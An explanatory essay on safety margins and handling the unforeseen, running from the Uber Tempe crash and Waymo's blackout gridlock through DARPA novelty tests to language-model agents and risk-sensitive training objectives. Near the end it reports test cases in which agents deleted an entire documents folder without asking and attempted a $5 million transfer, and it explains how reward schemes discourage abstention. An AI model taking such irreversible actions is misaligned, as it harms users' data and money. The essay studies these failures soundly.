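The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because it assigned no goals to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could use only their measured speed to predict that they would cross, and only if it kept recognizing them as pedestrians.

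People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross between junctions, although this was new to the software. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way. Their training also included practice with motorized dummies.

### One second for a smoother ride

The software recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but didn't brake. Uber had programmed it to wait for one second whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking force faster than a set limit. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The software didn't warn the operator when the delay began.

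Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because of false alarms, which would have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The company had given up safety margin for a smoother ride. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if braking that hard could still prevent the collision. In this case it couldn't, so 0.2 seconds before the impact the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

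The recorded speeds allow an estimate of the delay's effect. The car had about 22 m left when the software identified the danger.

| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed after 22 m |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking within Uber's limits | about 35 mph |
| Immediate braking with the faster build-up that Uber allowed later | about 23 mph |

Removing only the delay would have made little difference, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could change, so full force took 1.4 seconds to build up. Both rules made the ride smoother, and Uber had to change both to get most of the benefit. But most of the lost time came earlier, during the 4.4 seconds in which the software had detected the pedestrian but did not predict that she would enter the car's path.

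The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off in self-driving mode because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its emergency braking on, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

With both kinds of automatic braking restricted or off, safety depended on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. The board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in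 each car from two to one so it could test more cars.

The NTSB also cites research showing that people watch an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails, so a delay that relies on a human to step in becomes more dangerous as the software improves.

Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassified the object. It also added crossing between junctions as a possible goal for pedestrians. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognized the woman 4.5 seconds ahead and braked in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it had lowered its maximum testing speed from 45 mph to 25 mph.

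### A wider range of the wrong possibilities

A larger uncertainty set would not have solved the problem, because even the largest set covers only the states in the model. If the model includes only two futures for an object in the next lane, staying still and moving along the lane, an adversary that can choose any probabilities for these two still can't make the object move sideways.

A larger set can even make things worse. Once Clausewitz's traveller allows for a low enough chance of getting through, he stays at the inn, and this extra caution exposes him to any bandits waiting there.

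Designers can add a catch-all state for anything they haven't thought of, but this changes the plan only if the model specifies which actions make that state more likely or more harmful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something unforeseen leaves the traveller with nothing, whatever he does. The value of riding on falls from 8 to 7.2 and the value of staying falls from 6 to 5.4, so he still rides on.

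Uber's catch-all class, "other", had an optimistic default that treated unknown objects as stationary. A cautious default might treat them as able to move in any direction at walking pace, say 1.5 m/s. In the 5.2 seconds before the impact, such an object could travel 7.8 m, roughly the width of two lanes. The car would have detected the danger in time, but it would also have had to slow down for every unidentified bag or bush within two lanes of its path. The robot that freezes in a crowd has much the same problem. A catch-all state with a cautious default is practical only if the software can identify nearly everything it encounters.

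Some safety margins work even if nobody has listed the events they guard against. A car travelling at 25 mph that detects a person 1.2 seconds before reaching them has about 13 m left. With Uber's later braking limits, it needs about 11 m to stop, whether or not the model predicted that the person would be there. But a journey takes 80% longer at 25 mph than at 45 mph.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

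Another approach is to have the machine detect that something is wrong and do something safe, such as stopping or asking a human, without having to identify what has happened. A power cut in San Francisco tested this on a whole fleet.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Waymo's driverless taxis stopped mid-journey. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

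The software was already designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation before it crosses. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which must include many repeat crossings of the same junctions. The outage caused a sudden rise in confirmation requests, which led to a backlog, and in some cases the late responses added to the congestion.

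Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. The same rule can fail in a larger one. Suppose, for example, that ten people each answer a request in 30 seconds, so together they can handle 20 a minute. On a normal day, five requests arrive a minute, and almost every car gets a quick answer. If an outage raises this to 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front.

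Some of the waiting taxis were also blocking other taxis, according to an analysis by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

The reports support the view that a precaution that is sensible for one car caused delays when many cars took it at once. But this explanation comes from Waymo, and the independent reports confirm only that cars stopped and blocked traffic. Waymo does not report the number of requests or the waiting times, and it blames the gridlock mainly on the outage, so the backlog's share of the delay is unknown. The company had a reason to play down the backlog, which makes its admission more credible.

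Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It is now giving the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This makes the cars somewhat less cautious at each junction in order to keep traffic moving. Employing more people to answer the cars' requests would keep the caution, but most of them would have little to do on a normal day.

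A fallback also needs an alarm that is rarely wrong. Suppose a car meets a danger missing from its model once in 100,000 miles, and its alarm goes off falsely once in 1,000 miles. The car then makes about 100 unnecessary stops for every necessary one. Uber introduced its one-second delay to deal with false alarms like these.

### DARPA's definition of a surprise

DARPA, the American military's research agency, set up the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme to study novelty experimentally. According to *NovPhy* (2023), the programme counts a situation as novel if it violates an explicit or implicit assumption in the agent's model of the world. By this definition, the woman in Tempe was novel to Uber's software, though not to its staff.

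*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) describes an agent that starts with knowledge that works well in a range of environments. The environment then changes suddenly and without warning, and the agent's performance drops. From limited experience, the agent must work out when the change happened and what new knowledge will restore its performance.

To do this, the agent has to compare what happens with what it expected, find the part of its model that is wrong, and correct that part while it continues its task. Langley's example is an underwater vehicle that enters an unfamiliar region and starts to veer right. The cause could be a cross-current or a bent propeller, and each requires a different correction.

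SAIL-ON's first list had nine types of novelty: object classes, object attributes, representations, relations, interactions, capabilities, the environment, goals and context. For the underwater vehicle, an unfamiliar kind of kelp would be a new object class, and a chemical reaction that damages its batteries would be a new interaction. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) gives a later version with eight types, including new ones for other agents, rules and events, and three levels of difficulty (easy, medium and hard) for each novelty. Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, describe work to match the programme's types to military settings.

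### A new rule somewhere in a hundred games

One of the programme's tests used Monopoly. In each trial, an agent played 100 games against three standard computer players. At the start of one game or partway through it, the evaluators changed something without telling the agent, such as the rent for a hotel or the order of the properties on the board. The change stayed in place for the remaining games. The agents' developers did not know which changes to expect.

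The evaluators measured detection as the percentage of trials in which the agent correctly reported the change without an earlier false alarm. They measured recovery by dividing the agent's win rate after the change by a standard player's win rate before it.

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, entered an agent that looked only one move ahead. It estimated the value of each resulting position from figures such as rents and dice probabilities, and updated these figures when it observed a change. It also kept a safety margin by refusing any purchase that would leave it with too little cash or unable to pay the highest rent it might face in the next round.

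The table compares its results with those of the best competitor.

| Type of change | Detected | Games won | Competitor: detected | Competitor: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | – | 64% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 71% | 20% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 65% | 20% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 29% | 24% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 70% | 80% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94% | 90% | 69% |
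| Attribute, hard | 75% | 62% | 20% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 75% | 3% | 58% |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 78% | 13% | 51% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 82% | 20% | 68% |

The agent handled most changes well, but hard class novelties, such as new kinds of property or action, cut its win rate from 76% to 29%. With four players, an equal share would be 25%. The competitor, though weaker at the ordinary game, won 43% of games after these changes.

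Detecting a change was also quite separate from recovering from it. The agent noticed hard class novelties more often than hard representation novelties, but it did far worse after the class novelties. It could keep winning without noticing that properties had moved because it read much of the board's current state directly. Its formula for valuing positions may not have accounted for a new class of property or action. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues could not check this because the evaluators kept the changes secret to reuse them.

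Reducing false alarms slows detection. Suppose somebody loads a die so that it shows a six one time in three instead of one time in six. A detector designed for exactly this bias needs about 36 rolls on average to detect it if the allowed probability of a false alarm is about 1 in 20, and about 84 rolls if it is 1 in 1,000. The extra delay matters little when there is plenty of time, but Uber's car had only 5.6 seconds.

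### Correcting the model during the task

FF-Replan kept the same model of its actions when it replanned, but *NovelGym* (2024) describes several programs that change the model itself. WorldCloner learns a symbolic description of the normal world and uses it to detect when something differs. SPOTTER learns new actions when its planner can't reach the goal with the actions it already has.

The simplest repair is to change the stated conditions and effects of a known action. If a door now needs a key, the program adds "has key" to the conditions for opening it. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) argues that such repairs handle only novelties that can be derived from what the program already knows, so it combines planning with trial-and-error learning. When the plan fails, the agent explores until it finds a way past the obstacle, then returns to the plan.

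Learning a new model during operation works only if the agent survives its first mistakes and gets to try again. Langley assumes that the change is fairly stable and leaves most of the old model correct, because relearning everything would take too long. He also rules out methods that need millions of trials, unless a simulator is available. A Monopoly player that loses a game after a rule change can apply what it learned to the next game. But a drone flying over the Amazon with a spider's web tangled in one of its rotors, an example from *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (2022), may have only seconds to adapt.

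In Tempe, the learning took place between journeys, when engineers studied the crash and changed the software. The change may protect other pedestrians, but it came too late for the one the car hit. A fleet can learn from rare events this way if the harm from the first event is acceptable.

### Noticing without understanding

More recent tests apply the same idea to language-model agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer and reading the results. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built a program that finds a condition that a successful solution relies on and changes it, while keeping the instructions the same. If the solution saves its results in a certain folder, for example, the program might make that folder read-only. The program keeps a change only if the old solution now fails and another one works.

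The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on one set of 140 tasks, before and after such changes.

| Model | Original task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |

As in Monopoly, results on the normal task are an imperfect guide to recovery. GPT-5.4-mini came second on the original tasks but was more than 12 points behind DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the changed ones. The losses also depend on how Singh and colleagues chose the tasks. Every change deliberately broke a working solution, so the losses don't indicate how often agents would fail in ordinary use. The program also discarded any change that GPT-5.5 never overcame, which makes that model's results better than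 they would be on a wider selection.

The agents usually noticed that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognized the change in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 worked out the cause in 79% of attempts and revised its approach in 78%, while Grok-4.20 worked out the cause in only 55% and revised its approach in 47%. The weaker agents more often repeated what had just failed, as FF-Replan does at a jammed door. Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label the attempts, including its own, so these percentages depend on the accuracy of its labels.

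When the instructions described the change, but not how to deal with it, the agents recovered 72% of their lost performance on average. Most of the difficulty was therefore in discovering the change and responding to it partway through the task. More computation for reasoning also helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on changed tasks rose from 41.5% at the lowest reasoning setting to 61.9% at the highest, but Kimi-2.6 did worse at its highest setting than at its medium one.

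Singh and colleagues then tried training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to adapt. Ordinary training raised its success rate from 36.3% to 56.9% on original tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on changed tasks. When they replaced half of the training tasks with changed versions of the other half, the model reached 59.8% on original tasks and 29.5% on changed ones. Having it also state the purpose of each action, such as inspecting or diagnosing, raised these figures to 64.3% and 37.9%.

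The training therefore improved adaptation without lowering ordinary performance, as it did for some of the simulated walking robots. But the same program generated the changes for both training and testing, so the test changes were new examples of a familiar kind. On a harder set of tasks from another source, replacing half of the training tasks in this way raised the success rate after a change only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

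## Language-model agents and the objectives they are trained on

The agents in Singh and colleagues' tests use a language model to write each command as text. They don't search belief states or solve for the worst model in an uncertainty set. Most of the leading general systems of 2026 work this way. Companies train the model to predict text and then train it further with rewards. Such an agent can write a plan, test it or make a backup, but usually no separate algorithm makes it do so. How cautious it is depends largely on which behavior earned rewards during training.

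### One point for a right answer

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, give the standard objective. Their work comes partly from ByteDance Seed, the AI laboratory of the company that owns TikTok. Training maximizes

E[r(x, y)],

where x is a task from the training set, y is the model's response and r is the reward. In mathematics and programming, a checking program usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) and *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) start from the same average. *DéjàQ* (2026) adds a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. Companies may add other terms that they don't publish.

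A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each task. It scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If right responses earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and 4 of 16 are right, each right one scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

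When rewards are only 0 or 1, the average reward is the probability of success, so training on them encourages safety margins that help the agent complete its task. An agent that tests its code before submitting it will earn more reward, even if nobody told it to test. But this training doesn't reward the agent for protecting anything that the checker doesn't test.

Suppose an agent has to free up space on a server. If it deletes files without backing them up, it succeeds in 92% of attempts, fails harmlessly in 6% and loses irreplaceable data in 2%. If it makes a backup first, it sometimes runs out of time, so it succeeds in only 90% of attempts, but it never loses data. With one point for success and none for failure, deleting without a backup averages 0.92 points and backing up first averages 0.90. If losing data also subtracts 5 points, the averages are 0.82 and 0.90. The objective is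 average reward in both cases, but the agent learns to make backups only when the reward penalizes data loss.

The same arithmetic can discourage a model from admitting that it doesn't know. If a right answer earns a point, and "I don't know" and a wrong answer both earn nothing, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth making. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists reduced abstention among the side effects of RLVR, along with confidence that doesn't match accuracy. It also notes that some training schemes include a separate reward for well-judged refusals.

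### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Some researchers replace the average because training on it can make a model too narrow. Jiang and colleagues found that, given more than 256 attempts at each problem, several models solved fewer problems after GRPO training than before it. The training had made the models better at the solutions they already favoured and less likely to try others.

One alternative is to reward the best of k attempts, known as pass@k:

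E[max(r(y₁), …, r(yₖ))].

With right-or-wrong rewards, this is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. Jiang and colleagues instead use the average, over all tasks, of

(1/β) ln E[exp(βr)].

This is Howard and Matheson's 1972 formula with the sign of β reversed. A positive β gives extra weight to the best outcomes, a negative β to the worst, and a β close to zero gives the ordinary average.

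Suppose a model can use one of two methods on a task with partial credit. The steady method always scores 0.6, while the gamble scores 1 or 0 with equal probability.

| Objective | Steady method | Gamble | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.50 | steady |
| Best of two attempts | 0.60 | 0.75 | gamble |
| Exponential, β = 2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | gamble |
| Exponential, β = −2 | 0.60 | 0.28 | steady |
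| CVaR, worst 50% | 0.60 | 0 | steady |

When rewards are only right or wrong, the preference for gambling disappears within a single task, because a method with a higher chance of being right never scores lower under any of the objectives. The objectives differ mainly in how much weight they give each task. With β = 2, a small gain in accuracy on a problem the model almost never solves counts about 7.4 (e²) times as much as the same gain on one it almost always solves. Under the ordinary average, the two gains count equally.

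Jiang and colleagues first tested their method on a choice among 100 options with fixed rewards. The program initially strongly favoured an option worth 0.6, although another was worth 1. When trained on the average-reward objective, it stayed with that option, but with β of 4 or more it found the better one.

They then trained language models on mathematics problems. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on six benchmarks, for three of the models.

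| Model | One attempt: GRPO | One attempt: β method | 32 attempts: GRPO | 32 attempts: β method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.4 | 21.3 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.6 | 28.6 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.7 | 30.3 | 48.1 | 53.1 |

The new method improved results more with 32 attempts than with one, partly because it made the 7B model less reliable on some easy problems. About 8% of problems went from never being solved to being solved up to 40% of the time, while the reverse happened for 3%. But 3% of problems went from always being solved to being solved less often, and the reverse happened for only 1%.

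This trade-off is good for someone looking for a proof, who can discard 31 failed attempts, but much less useful for an agent that transfers money, because its first attempt takes effect.

### Hard problems and harmful answers

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst fraction of cases, seems better suited to caution. But its effect in training language models depends on what the "worst cases" are.

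For Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, they are sets of problems on which the model scores badly. A single right-or-wrong answer gives little information, so their program groups five problems into a bundle with a score from 0 to 5. It then maximizes

(1 + ω) a L + (b − a) M.

Here L is the average score of the lowest fraction a of bundles, and M is the average score of the bundles between fractions a and b. They used a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. If ω = 1, a point gained in the lowest fifth counts twice as much as a point gained in the middle, and a point gained in the top fifth does not count.

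A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way averaged 46.65% on six hard mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.41% for GRPO and 43.87% for DAPO, the best competitor. Some of the differences on individual benchmarks amount to only a few problems. On the 2025 AIME, which has 30 problems, the new method scored 33.3% and DAPO 30.0%, a difference of one problem. The gains were also smaller on other kinds of task, such as a programming benchmark on which the new method scored 26.8% and GRPO 25.8%.

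Ren and colleagues also tried giving extra weight to the highest-scoring bundles. After the first 50 training steps, this version improved from 52% to 54% on a set of mathematics problems, while the risk-averse version improved from 52% to 56%. They concluded that seeking risk is a mistake, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found it useful.

The disagreement comes mostly from how they apply the term. Ren and colleagues rank scores across all problems, so the highest scores come mainly from easy ones. Jiang and colleagues look for the best attempt at each problem, which gives more weight to problems where few attempts succeed. Both successful methods therefore concentrate on hard problems. Neither trains an agent to keep a safety margin when its actions have consequences.

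Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use CVaR to reduce harmful answers. For each prompt x, the program considers the worst fraction α of the model's possible responses Y, and it maximizes

Eₓ[CVaR_α(G(x, Y))],

where G is the reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. An ordinary average would let many very safe answers make up for a few terrible ones.

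Their baselines include an earlier method that trains a separate model for each α. The table compares the versions trained on the worst 10% and the worst 90% of responses. Higher scores are better, and the last two columns are close to ordinary averages.

| Task | Worst 20%, trained at 10% | Worst 20%, trained at 90% | Worst 80%, trained at 10% | Worst 80%, trained at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers | 8.48 | 5.57 | 9.14 | 8.74 |
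| Writing positive film reviews | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxic language | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.086 | −0.094 |

Training on the worst 10% improved the bad cases in all three tasks. It lowered the near-average score only for film reviews, by 0.10, and that difference is uncertain because results varied by about 0.25 between training runs. As with some of the simulated walking robots, training for bad cases didn't necessarily make ordinary performance worse. But the model was very small, with 70 million parameters, and automatic classifiers did the scoring.

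Liu and colleagues' method trains one model that accepts α as a setting, so the user can choose a stricter level for medical advice than for fiction. On the task of avoiding harmful answers, it came within 0.04 points of models trained separately for each level. It added about 1% to the number of parameters and 8% to the training time per update.

Putting the desired risk level in the original model's prompt worked much less well than training. It raised the score on the worst 20% of answers from −2.83 to 0.98, while the trained model scored 8.54. Larger models are better at following instructions, so the difference might be smaller for them.

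### Checking before an irreversible step

An answer to a single prompt is easier to make safe than a long series of actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's information from the changes it makes to the world. The agent can always return to an earlier point in its text and continue from there, but it can't always undo its actions. For example, it can't reverse a settled payment or recover a file after deleting the only copy. Backing up the file first adds a safety margin by making the deletion reversible.

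*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents know when to stop and ask. In one case, the instructions began with making an archive copy of a single file and ended with permanently deleting everything in the documents folder. This suggests a mistake in the instructions, but an agent running Gemini 3 Flash deleted everything without asking for confirmation. In another case, an agent attempted a $5 million transfer that failed only because the account lacked the funds, so a test based only on the final balance would count its behaviour as safe.

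These cases illustrate a type of failure but don't establish how often it happens. They also show how following instructions can conflict with caution. If training rewards an agent for completing requests and none of those requests is mistaken, stopping to ask can only lower its score.

Agents can also miss facts that they could have looked up. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Ok, 2026) studies tasks whose instructions leave out important details. Its procedure makes the agent predict what an action should achieve, think of specific ways it could be wrong, and test them before taking it. The agent can run these tests using existing observations or further actions that don't change anything.

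Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a flatmate for last month's electricity. The payment should settle the bill, but the user may already have paid, so the agent checks past transactions. If it finds a payment, it doesn't make another. This is like a contingent plan with a sensing action before the irreversible step, except that the agent also has to decide what to look for.

Taking extra steps to check made agents more successful as well as more careful on difficult tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated everyday apps. The procedure raised the success rate by 14.9 percentage points over the best competing method when the model used its thinking mode, and by 25.2 points when it did not. The gain may be smaller with thinking mode because models already do some of this checking when they reason at length.

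The result also suggests that an agent can recognize a risk without acting on it. Oh and Ok conclude that agents have an "underused capacity" to recognize and correct wrong actions. Similarly, Grok-4.20 often detected the changes in Singh and colleagues' tests without revising its approach. A model's answer to "Is this action risky?" is therefore weak evidence of what it will do when it isn't asked.

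A separate program can do some of the checking. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a fixed check examines each action before it takes effect and allows it or rejects it with a message that lets the agent try again. The check requires no further calls to the language model. The benchmark includes 640 code edits in 224 files, with the correct result of each edit set in advance so that testers can spot edits that fail without an error message.

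For example, an agent might try to change a line that occurs twice in a file. A program that changes the first occurrence may damage the wrong part without reporting a problem, while a strict check can reject the edit and require the agent to specify which occurrence it means. But the check can't determine whether the agent should change that line at all. That requires a test against the user's actual situation, as in Oh and Ok's procedure.

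### Nearly five hours or 27 minutes

The drop in agents' reliability on longer tasks is easier to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and has agents attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%, and defines the 80% horizon the same way.

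Aigazine reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the same tests. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a collection of LessWrong posts, gives the corresponding figures for GPT-5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 min | 37 s | 6.5 | newer |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | older |
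| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 | older |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 | newer |

The last pair is from February 2026. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations the following month, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval ran from just under 2 hours to more than 20. The table is therefore only weak evidence that the gap between the horizons is growing, and METR finds that both have followed very similar trends.

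METR fits a curve to each model's results. According to METR (2026), the horizon at a success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where h is the 50% horizon and a larger β means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two published horizons imply a β of about 0.58. The same curve would give a 90% horizon of about 7 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds.

The figure for 99% is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't report such horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems. The curve's estimate of 7 minutes for 90% reliability could therefore easily be far off. Above 30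 minutes, difficulty increases with length, so most of the gap between 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes reflects a real difference in difficulty.

Someone who wants 80% reliability instead of 50% from Claude Opus 4.5 would have to give it tasks about a tenth as long. Dividing a long task into short ones doesn't by itself make the whole task 80% reliable. If a job consisted of eleven independent 27-minute pieces and all had to succeed, an agent with an 80% chance on each would complete the job about 9% of the time. If somebody checked each piece and the agent could make a second, independent attempt at any that failed, the figure would rise to about 64%.

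The outcomes of repeated attempts at a task are often not independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, one attempt per task gives a 50% success rate overall. Allowing a second attempt raises that to 58%, compared with 75% if the outcomes were independent, and unlimited attempts would raise it only to 67%. Spare time for retries therefore gives an agent much less margin when it lacks the skill or information to do the task.

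Marcus makes a similar point about the headline figures in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability and that models still have plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks at success rates of 80% or 95%. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. This weakness is consistent with a training method that works best when a program can check the answer, but it doesn't prove that the training is the cause.

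Neither horizon measures deliberate caution. The gap between them shows how much shorter a task has to be for the same agent to succeed more often. It doesn't show the effect of choosing a slower, safer way to do the same task. A more skilled agent can have a longer 80% horizon without keeping any extra safety margin.

METR's tasks also give agents little reason to be cautious. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's description of them as "unpunishing". Few limit resources, and none involve other agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the time horizon, attributes the horizon's growth mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning and tool use. Adapting after a mistake is closer to FF-Replan's replanning after an unexpected outcome than to preparing for one in advance, such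 as by carrying a spare tyre.

To measure deliberate caution, an experimenter could give an agent two versions of a task, one where it can undo mistakes and one where it can't. An agent that hedges would run more checks and make more backups in the second version. Comparing its speed and success rate across the two versions would show how much efficiency it gives up for the extra safety.
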